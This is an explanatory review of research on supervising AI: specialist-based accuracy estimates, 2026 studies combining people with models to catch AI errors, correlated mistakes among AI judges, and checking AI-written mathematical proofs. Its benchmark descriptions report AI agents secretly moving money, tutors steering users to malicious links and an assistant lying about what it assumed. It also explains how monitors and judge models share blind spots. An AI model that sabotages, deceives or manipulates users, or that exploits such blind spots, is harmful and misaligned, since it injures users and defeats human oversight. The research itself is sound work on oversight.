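### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues tested the estimates on four exam benchmarks, using small OpenAI models. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, MedQA consists of medical licensing questions, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and MATH consists of mathematics problems converted to multiple choice. The first two estimates in the table each used 300 labels, or 120 for GPQA. The mixed estimate used the same number of confirmed answers plus K − 1 times as many ruled-out options. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs, with the typical standard error of one run after the ± sign.

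| Benchmark (options) | Full answer key | Confirmed only | Ruled-out only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (10) | 78.0 | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA (4) | 92.7 | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (4) | 59.5 | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH (5) | 44.2 | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |
| MATH, with written reasoning (5) | 83.9 | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 |

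The estimates behave as the formulas predict. The mixed estimate is the most precise, but it uses far more labels. On MMLU-Pro, adding 2,700 ruled-out options to 300 confirmed answers reduced the standard error by only 0.6 points.

Two further datasets come closer to the intended use. The EDINET-Bench task is to identify a Japanese company's industry from its financial report, with 16 options, and the Medical Abstracts task is to identify the category of disease a research abstract is about. On the original 496 financial reports, ruled-out options alone gave a useless accuracy estimate of 10.8%, with a standard error of 16.5 points. An extended set of 3,269 reports gave 26.6 ± 5.9%, compared with 21.7 ± 2.9% from confirmed answers and 22.6 ± 2.6% from the mixture. On Medical Abstracts, all three estimates were between 68.8% and 70.4%, with standard errors of about one point.

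No specialist took part in any of these tests. The researchers generated every label from the answer key, so each rejection was correct and each wrong option was equally likely to be ruled out. The results confirm the mathematics, but they don't show whether real specialists could supply such labels or would know anything the model doesn't.

The same is true of the training experiments. These used ADAS and AFlow, two programs that search for good workflows (sequences of calls to a language model). Both normally score each candidate workflow against known answers and use the scores to guide the search. Yin and colleagues instead scored the candidates against ruled-out options, using either q or the accuracy calculated from it. They ran the search on 88 questions for GPQA and 120 for each of the other datasets, then tested the best workflow on several hundred new questions.

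| Dataset | ADAS, scored by q | ADAS, scored by estimated accuracy | AFlow, scored by q | AFlow, scored by estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| MATH | 88.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Medical Abstracts | 61.6 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 |

The better version of each search outperformed every hand-designed workflow in the comparison. On Medical Abstracts, for example, ADAS found a workflow that first lists the main medical principles in an abstract and then classifies it. But the hand-designed workflows involved no search, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels and how much came from trying many candidates.

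Yin and colleagues attribute the differences between the two scores to the greater variance of estimated accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because both scores rank the candidates in the same order on the same labels. The search may respond to the size of a score as well as the ranking, or the gaps of four to six points for ADAS may partly reflect chance. Chance could certainly play a part, since the standard error of a workflow's estimated accuracy is about 12 points with one ruled-out option for each of 88 GPQA questions.

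### Whether specialists are right about their own fields

In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) collected data from real people on a simpler task. They showed online workers a picture with four possible labels and asked them to choose one that didn't fit. Between 2.8% and 5.2% of the chosen labels did fit the picture, depending on the dataset. The workers also favoured "airplane" and "automobile", and when the picture showed a vehicle they tended to choose an animal.

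Partitioned supervision removes such favourites because the organisers choose the option. It doesn't remove the mistakes. If a share η of the ruled-out options are actually right, and these mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the average estimate is:

A + η(1 − KA)

When η is 4% and the true accuracy is 70%, the estimate falls to 63% with four options and to 46% with ten. A small error rate lowers the estimate this much because the formula multiplies every wrongly ruled-out answer by K − 1.

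With one of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested, an image classifier also reached only 35% accuracy when trained on the workers' labels, compared with 64% when trained on artificial, error-free labels. They found that wrong labels caused most of the drop. Choosing the training settings with complementary labels alone lowered accuracy by up to about five more points.

These workers were not specialists. Specialists should make fewer mistakes about their own subject, but they may be biased towards it. In *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003), 32 physicians from four branches of internal medicine each worked on four cases. They considered more diagnoses from their own branch than from others and judged them more probable, including in cases that belonged to another branch. The commentary *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses* warns that specialists may read too much into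 signs of the diseases they treat, partly because they fear missing a rare one.

Such specialists would say yes too often, and most often to wrong options that look right, which may be the same ones that mislead the model. Suppose each four-option question has one such option, and the model chooses it whenever it is wrong. Suppose also that the specialist responsible for that option says yes to it half the time, and that all other judgements are correct. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the ruled-out options then give an accuracy estimate of 82%, because the specialists too rarely reject the model's mistakes. The confirmed answers give 57%, because a third of them are false. The organisers should therefore compare the two estimates before combining them, since a large gap indicates that an assumption has failed.

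### Options that belong to no field, and answers that are missing

The method also needs each option to belong to one field. Industries meet this requirement and categories of disease roughly do, although Yin and colleagues found no public medical benchmark whose options correspond to medical specialties. Most exam questions don't meet it. One chemist might be responsible for all four options of a GPQA question, and the five possible answers to a mathematics problem don't belong to different fields. A simulation can still rule out an option on these benchmarks, but the labels no longer represent what a panel of specialists could provide.

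The right answer must also be among the options. If it isn't, every specialist can truthfully say no, and whatever the model picks is wrong. With four options, a random specialist rules out the model's choice a quarter of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 25% on these questions when the true figure is zero. Asking the specialists in turn also fails if the organisers stop after three rejections and accept the fourth option. Putting some questions to the whole panel would reveal the problem, since nobody would say yes.

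### Errors between fields

The answer may not lie in any single field, because the error can be between fields. In their slides, Yin and colleagues give debugging as an example of partitioned supervision, with an engineer who reports that "the issue is not on our end". Every team might say this truthfully even though the system fails.

Xu and Sun (2024), in *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, describe such a case in Spark, a program for processing large amounts of data. Spark reads a compressed file whose reported size is −1, and this value fails one of Spark's checks. The team that supplies the file might say that −1 normally marks an unknown size, while the Spark team might reply that a size can't be negative. Both would be right about their own system, but the failure occurs because the two systems use different rules. Xu and Sun point out that such interactions become more complex as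 the systems themselves become smaller and simpler.

In this case the split leaves out something relevant to the answer. Adding "the connection between the two systems" as an option doesn't help unless someone knows both systems well enough to judge it. The number of possible connections also grows quickly with the number of fields. Ten fields have 45 pairs, and some errors involve three or more fields.

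Even a fault inside one system can be hard to assign to the right team. *How Bad Can a Bug Get?* (2019) describes an experiment in which faults were planted in OpenStack, a platform for running cloud services. In 37.5% of the failures, the effects spread to other services. A team whose service breaks may think the fault is its own when it began elsewhere, and the team responsible may see nothing wrong.

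In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) looked for these errors by testing systems together. They found 15 new discrepancies when they tested Spark with Hive, a system for storing and querying data. Partitioned supervision has no comparable step, because two specialists never examine a question together.

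## Two broad tests in 2026

Jain and colleagues showed that people and a more accurate AI could together outperform either alone, but only on fact-checking. Two studies in 2026 tested whether this carries over to other tasks. They recorded whether the people and the model were each right on every question, so they could measure opportunity and risk directly instead of estimating them from average scores. Both studies found many model errors that people could have corrected, but gained very little when they tried to use those corrections.

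The three studies aren't independent, because Rishub Jain was first author on the fact-checking paper and led the two later studies. He now works at Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind staff founded to develop human-AI complementarity. Researchers with that goal have no obvious reason to understate their gains, so the small gains they report are easier to believe.

### Nine sources and one model

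*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) reported results on 1,886 questions from nine sources. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer was taken as final. Three to five people also answered each question, from a pool of 420 online workers with no special expertise. They could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so some of the "human" answers may reflect help from AI.

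The researchers dropped one source of questions, the short factual set SimpleQA Verified, because GPT-5-mini scored 98.3% on it, which left people almost nothing to correct. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set confidence thresholds and tested the results on the other 952. The table gives percentages, with people's answers combined by majority vote.

| Source | Task | People | AI | Opportunity |
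|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Facts that take one or more web searches | 69.4 | 86.7 | 6.1 |
| QuALITY | Questions about long stories | 61.1 | 80.6 | 8.9 |
| BIG-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | 29.7 | 61.6 | 6.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.3 | 68.2 | 10.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 12.5 | 19.3 | 5.7 |
| Hidden Agenda | Spotting manipulation by an AI tutor | 83.3 | 81.7 | 11.7 |
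| SHADE-Arena | Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 42.2 | 57.8 | 21.9 |
| Web of Lies | Spotting an assistant that argues for a wrong answer | 73.3 | 81.7 | 11.7 |
| All | | 49.9 | 68.9 | 8.9 |

If people and the AI had made errors independently, the opportunity would have been 0.499 × 0.311, or 15.5%. The actual figure is 8.9% because they tended to fail on the same questions.

The best form of hybridisation, which chose between the two answers by confidence, scored 69.3%, getting four more questions right than the AI alone. People were right and the AI was wrong on 85 questions, but the rule chose the human answer on only nine of these. Since the net gain was four, the rule must also have replaced about five correct AI answers with wrong ones. The gain could easily be due to chance, and the researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% probability of detecting an effect that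 small.

The large opportunity on SHADE-Arena is less certain than it looks. About two thirds of its transcripts show an agent that completed a harmful secret task, so someone who called every transcript suspicious would have outscored both the people and the AI. The rest count as harmless because the agent didn't complete its secret task, but it may have tried, and a judge who called the transcript suspicious for that reason would be marked wrong.

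Xu and colleagues also read the questions on which people and the AI disagreed. On FACTS Search, the questions that only people got right needed a single lookup, while the AI did better on questions that required chaining several facts. On Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation, such as steering a user towards finding a researcher's email address, and the AI caught suspicious links and code. A rule based on the type of question might use these differences, but people and the AI disagreed on only 13 of the 60 Hidden Agenda test transcripts.

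### Two suggested answers or a list of subtasks

The researchers then tried two forms of assistance on the 122 questions where the AI was least confident. In top-2 assistance, GPT-5-mini wrote its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and a person read both before answering.

Subtask delegation had four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini split the question into subtasks, about nine on average.
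2. It answered each subtask and stated its confidence between 0 and 1.
3. A person answered every subtask where this confidence was below 0.8, and could override the other answers.
4. GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final one.

The table gives the number of questions right by majority vote.

| Source | Questions | People alone | Top-2 | Delegation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
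| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden Agenda | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| SHADE-Arena | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Web of Lies | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Top-2 assistance raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%, though the majority vote improved by only four questions. Most of the individual gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. On those questions, people adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time, which Xu and colleagues call over-reliance. People did often accept wrong answers, but they did no worse on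 these questions than people without help.

Delegation beat unassisted people by 10 percentage points (two questions) on FACTS Search, 25 points (four questions) on QuALITY and 18 points (two questions) on Humanity's Last Exam. The FACTS Search result fits the idea best. A typical question there asks for a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events, and a person can look up each fact separately. The AI left about half of these subtasks to people, and together they did better than either did alone.

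The larger gain on QuALITY is weak evidence about human supervision, because the AI gave people only 0.5% of the subtasks there and the final score was the same as the AI's own. Delegation scored higher than unassisted people mainly because it replaced their answers with the AI's.

On GPQA Diamond, delegation lowered accuracy by 41.7 points, from six correct answers to one. The one correct answer was to a chemical synthesis question whose steps had a natural order. The other questions required several pieces of expert knowledge at once, such as reading a molecule's spectrum while working out its symmetry. In some cases the AI answered every subtask with high confidence, passed nothing to a person and still got the final answer wrong.

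Part of the fall may be due to the order of the answers. The correct answer on GPQA Diamond was always the first option, and people chose the first option 38% of the time there, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice questions. Choosing it more often may have raised the unassisted score that delegation fell short of.

### How the question got lost

With delegation, all 17 answers on the three deception sources were wrong, whereas people alone got nine right. The paper's introduction describes this as a gain of zero, but its detailed results show that accuracy fell to zero.

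In one Hidden Agenda transcript, an AI tutor talks about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away. In a SHADE-Arena transcript, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered all of them itself. In both cases the subtasks covered the subject of the conversation, and none was about whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

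On Web of Lies, the model did check the false claim the assistant was promoting, but its questions to people were about sources and possible motives, not about whether the assistant was being deceptive.

The questions had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have got about half of them right. A score of zero out of 17 suggests that many of the final answers contained no verdict, which would be unsurprising if the model had only gardening advice to combine.

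The split had left out the question, and people had little chance to restore it because the model gave them only 2% to 13% of the subtasks on these sources. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour. They also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, which would keep the context that the split removed.

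It is also unclear what people saw during delegation. According to the paper's methods section and interface description, people saw the AI's proposed answers to the subtasks, but according to its results section, they did not. This matters because Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of over-reliance in this condition to people not having seen the AI's answers.

### Eight safety-related datasets

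Shi and colleagues published a larger study in October 2026, with 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Each dataset resembles some part of supervising AI, such as deciding whether an AI's message is deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which of two replies a user preferred. The raters were 416 online workers. Three of them answered each question in each condition, giving 35,613 judgements. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

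People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Their results overlapped as follows:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The oracle ceiling was therefore 78.0%, almost 13 points above Sonnet. The results for Gemini were similar, with an opportunity of 13.2% and a ceiling of 76.6%.

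The choice of datasets made a large opportunity more likely. Shi and colleagues examined more than 40 benchmarks and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a benchmark because models already did too well on it. For example, the screening model scored 95.8% on a test of spotting backdoors in code. The 12.7% therefore applies to tasks that are still difficult for models, not to AI supervision in general.

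They also required at least 90% of the reference answers to be correct, which leaves room for errors that affect the measurement. A question can count as an opportunity when the model is right but both the people and the answer key are wrong. The researchers found one SHADE-Arena transcript in which the agent did leak data, as the model had said, but the label marked the model's verdict as wrong.

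### What people contributed

Some of the opportunity came from differences in caution. In a set of household-robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Among safe tasks, Sonnet correctly accepted 15 that people refused, while people accepted only one that Sonnet refused. People may have noticed dangers that Sonnet missed, or they may just have refused more often. If they just refused more often, instructing Sonnet to refuse more readily could achieve much of the same improvement without human help.

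The same doubt is clearer in CulturalBench, a dataset about customs in different countries. Raters had to mark four statements about each custom as true or false, and in 93% of the questions exactly one was true. When Sonnet marked several statements as true, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 96 questions, and the reverse on 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one, it was right and people wrong on 133 questions, and the reverse on 20.

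A rule that used the human answer whenever Sonnet marked more than one statement would have answered 73 more of the 1,227 questions correctly, a gain of about six percentage points. This estimate was made after seeing the answers, so the gain on new questions could be smaller. Anyone who knew the pattern could also tell Sonnet that usually only one statement is true, so a better prompt might supply part of what people appear to add, as in the 2022 experiment with the chat assistant.

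### Whether a second model could replace the person

People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, so a developer who used a second model instead of people to save money could leave more errors uncorrected. This was true even though the two models come from different companies and each was more accurate overall than the people on the held-out questions. Pairing a model with people gave an oracle ceiling of 78.1% to 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for the two models together.

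The reason is that the two models made more similar errors. Let h and a be the accuracy of the people and the AI, and let C be the share of questions that both get wrong, minus the share we would expect if their errors were independent. Then:

Ω = h(1 − a) − C

φ = C / √(h(1 − h) × a(1 − a))

The second quantity, φ, is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both parties always fail on the same questions. With h = 0.625 and a = 0.653, independent errors would give an opportunity of 21.7%. The measured opportunity is 12.7%, which is 9 points lower, so C is 9 points and φ is about 0.39. On the held-out questions, Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 for people paired with a model and 0.60 for Sonnet paired with Gemini.

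This problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures the similarity of language models by how much their mistakes overlap, after adjusting for chance agreement. It finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that a model acting as judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. If a developer uses one strong model to supervise another, the supervisor may therefore approve mistakes that both models tend to make.

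Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. A common formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Here n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one question in the entire test.

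*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) got a somewhat better result, with ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not simply account for the shared errors, so choosing judges from different developers does not reliably prevent them. By the same formula, two judges are worth 1.4 independent ones if their correlation is 0.41, and 1.25 if it is 0.60. A person adds more independent evidence than a second model, but much less than a fully independent judge would.

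### How assistance removed the corrections

Shi and colleagues adapted both forms of assistance from the earlier study. In top-N assistance, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers with reasons. The interface showed the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence to discourage people from simply taking Sonnet's top answer.

In iterative subtask delegation, Gemini first stated the aim of the whole task and explained how each subtask served it. This step was meant to prevent the failure on deception. Gemini then answered each subtask several times and measured its confidence by how often the answers agreed. The interface filled in high-confidence answers, which people could edit, and left the others blank. Gemini could then split unresolved subtasks further or write a final answer for the person to review.

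The table shows people's accuracy in per cent on all 3,957 questions. The two assisted ceilings and the figures for questions the model got right can be calculated from the other published figures.

| | Alone, compared with Sonnet | Top-N from Sonnet | Alone, compared with Gemini | Delegation with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| Model right | 76 | 84 | 78 | 89 |
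| Model wrong | 36.7 | 20.6 | 36.2 | 21.8 |
| Oracle ceiling | 78.0 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 71.4 |

Delegation made people two points more accurate overall but lowered the ceiling by about five points, because people made many of the same mistakes as Gemini. The correlation between people's errors and Gemini's rose from about 0.4 to about 0.7 with delegation and to about 0.6 with top-N assistance. The latter is roughly the correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's, so people who had seen a model's suggestions were about as poor a source of independent corrections as a second model.

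The effects also varied widely between tasks. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently. People knew little about this, and the models knew more. On FACTS Search, top-N assistance lowered accuracy by 26 points, probably because Sonnet wrote its suggestions without web access, while people could have searched for the answer.

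Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. Sometimes Sonnet preferred a wrong answer even though its list included the correct one. In these cases on Liar's Bench, the dataset about deceptive messages, people who picked a listed answer chose the correct one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, but they may have been swayed by its written reasons. They may also have found the same wrong answer plausible independently.

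One Liar's Bench conversation shows how this can happen. A user asks an AI which statement about eating disorders fits their demographic group, and the AI picks one that assumes the user is male. The user then asks what the AI knows about their gender, and the AI says it has no such information. All three unassisted raters recognised the reply as deceptive. Sonnet's main suggestion was that the reply was truthful, and its alternative mentioned the earlier assumption. Two of the three assisted raters chose the main suggestion.

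Delegation had a different weakness, which was that the model answered most of the subtasks itself. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. In a question about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, the subtasks asked which reply showed more empathy and which was better overall. Gemini's answers favoured the same reply, so the subtasks only repeated its opinion. All three assisted raters chose that reply, while all three unassisted raters correctly chose the other.

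Partial answers could also mislead people when the model knew the full answer. On its own, Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from the birth years of two other people. But under delegation, people saw individual facts instead of Gemini's answer. Three raters each started from a different fact, and each named a different wrong director.

### How far to trust the comparison

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate studies, and it isn't clear from their records whether they assigned people at random. On the household-robot dataset, only 11 people provided all 1,920 unassisted ratings, compared with 21 people for top-N assistance and 43 for delegation. Unassisted people judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for the assisted groups. A few unusually careful raters could account for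 much of that difference.

Weaker raters are a poor explanation for the overall pattern, though. If the assisted groups had simply been less able, they should also have done worse on questions the model got right, but they did considerably better. Corrections also fell with both methods. But the two methods used different models, so the study can't show which method is better.

Xu and colleagues had found no such fall with top-2 assistance. They used only questions on which the AI was least confident. Unassisted people corrected just 19% of its errors on those questions, so the rate had little room to fall. Shi and colleagues also included questions on which the model was confidently wrong.

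Such comparisons can easily go wrong, and the researchers in the later study corrected two errors before reporting their results. On FACTS Search, the unassisted condition initially had about seven answers per question, while the assisted conditions had about three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so assistance looked worse than it was. On CulturalBench, the software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because people had written them in an unexpected format, which made delegation look better than it was.

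### Why better calibration did not help

Shi and colleagues tested 260 routing configurations. Each combined one dataset, one measure of the model's confidence, one way of rescaling that measure and one pairing of a model with assisted or unassisted people. For each configuration, they used the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which biases the result upward. The average was still 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model alone.

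This is a strict comparison, because organisers wouldn't know in advance which party was better on each dataset. Compared with the model alone across all the held-out questions, some hybrids did slightly better. Combining Sonnet with unassisted people raised accuracy from 67.0% to about 68%, a statistically significant gain but a small part of the 12 points available. This hybrid gained most, about five points, on FACTS Search, where Sonnet and the people were almost equally accurate. The hybrid with people who had seen top-N suggestions gained at most 0.4 points, which could be chance.

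Better calibration would not necessarily help, because a confidence score can be well calibrated and still useless for routing. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 questions and states 70% confidence on every one. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but because they are all the same, they don't show which 30 answers a person should check.

Routing needs a score that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Sonnet's stated confidence reached 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68. Rescaling the confidence scores brought them closer to the models' actual accuracy, but standard methods never reverse the order of two answers, so a wrong answer that scored above a right one can't end up below it.

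The data from Xu and colleagues show why a moderately good score isn't enough:

| Who was right | Questions | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 0.77 |
| Only people | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

A low threshold mostly catches questions that neither people nor the AI got right, where switching to the human answer does not change accuracy. A higher threshold catches more of the 85 questions that only people got right, but also some of the 266 that only the AI got right. Even when the researchers chose the threshold using the test answers, accuracy rose only to 69.5%.

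On the deception sources, Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring or rescaling GPT-5-mini's confidence, and all had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Shi and colleagues saw a related problem on unsafe household-robot tasks, where Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 tasks that people got right. The simplest rule used the human answer only when people agreed with each other more than Sonnet's five answers did, so it kept Sonnet's wrong answer on all 39 tasks.

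The researchers also tried routing questions by content. They gave a language model written rules based on patterns from the earlier study, such as sending questions about social manipulation to people and questions about technical sabotage to the AI. On average, this did no better than using the AI alone. The patterns may have been too specific to the earlier questions, or the model may have applied them badly. It classified 20 of 54 logic puzzles differently when the researchers added examples to its instructions.

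Training a model to recognise its own errors looks more promising. Shi and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3.5-9B to predict whether its answers were correct. On SHADE-Arena and Web of Lies, these predictions had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for counting how often repeated answers agreed. But when they used the predictor for routing on the new datasets, the combination of Qwen and people still didn't consistently outperform the better of the two.

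## Proofs and safety research written by AI

Shi and colleagues could measure what people contributed because every question in their study had a known answer. Research questions have no known answers, and even experts may struggle to judge research done by an AI. The difficulty depends on the subject. A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, which leaves people less to judge, but no similar check exists for the claim that an AI system is safe.

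### What a computer settles

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%, and that 42% come with a complete proof in Lean.

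Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a computer can check that every step follows by fixed rules. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the steps are so basic that checking them takes no expertise. Because the computer checks every step, a flaw can't go unnoticed in a long argument as it could in the physics debates.

People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one the mathematicians meant. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the statement in Lean takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read those nine lines and let the computer check the proof.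 Few tasks split this well, because the judge has very little to check and the machine combines the other parts without error.

Even a short formal statement takes some skill to read. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a formula that looks like ordinary arithmetic may mean something else. When *On mass-produced math* appeared four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

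A project can also compile without proving its main theorem. Lean's "sorry" keyword lets an author skip a step, and a central theorem may depend on a skipped step in another file. A program can find these gaps. It is harder to tell whether a theorem is weaker than the one in the paper, so *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) treats the two checks separately.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) makes the second check easier for a paper's author. It links each assumption of the Lean theorem to the assumption it came from in the paper, so the author can confirm them one at a time without reading the proofs. For one paper, the Lean code ran to 136 files and about 26,000 lines. The method works because the author knows what the theorem was supposed to say, which is information the computer doesn't have.

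OpenAI's manuscripts have no such author. For a famous problem, any specialist can fill this role. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the more specific questions, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. If so, it isn't clear whose meaning the formal statement should match.

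### A correct theorem with an unchecked paper

A Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a small example. The theorem is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for all x ≥ −1

ChatGPT was given a false proof that factorises the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, and was asked for a Lean version. It found the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and produced a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

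They found similar mismatches in the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI published in September 2026. In one place the paper states a bound that requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean code proves a weaker bound that requires five. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

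Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. The result is about mathematical texts in general, so a mathematician can still compare one short theorem with its translation. Comparing a whole argument is harder. A reader who wants to reuse an idea from the paper needs the written steps to be right, and the certificate doesn't cover them.

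### How the manuscripts have held up

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three was among the papers with Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the problems, while Infobae says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

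Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof and wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

The model's failures affect how far its published results can be trusted. Suppose that on 1% of the roughly 3,600 problems it couldn't solve, the model had written a wrong but convincing proof. About 36 of the published results would then be false. Lean would reject false proofs, so these would all be among the roughly 216 results without a Lean proof, and about one in six of those would be wrong. The 1% is only a guess, but nobody outside OpenAI can improve on it without knowing more about the failed attempts.

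Checking by other AI models is a weak substitute. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript that GPT-6 Pro drafted and another OpenAI system reviewed. A checking tool called OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof. The tool also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after the corrections.

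Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University also harshly criticised some of the texts, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he had looked at were better at citing other people's work. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, some reviewers found explanations that made no sense and results that others had already published, and checking everything could take years.

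Some mathematicians are using the results anyway. OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, let the number theorist Dongryul Kim avoid some technical difficulties in his own work. As of late November, nobody had verified the proof, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays reporting from the Financial Times.

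Anthropic took 11 days in September to produce a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and in November its researchers announced that the same work now takes 30 hours. The share of results without a Lean proof may therefore shrink quickly. But mathematicians can't learn from a Lean proof whether a result is important. The 372 problems include 90 from a list of the 500 most important open ones, but AI models chose the problems on that list. A result's importance can also change quickly. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and 72news.ru reports that researchers have verified the proof. If the proof holds, October's claim about the zeta function follows from it.

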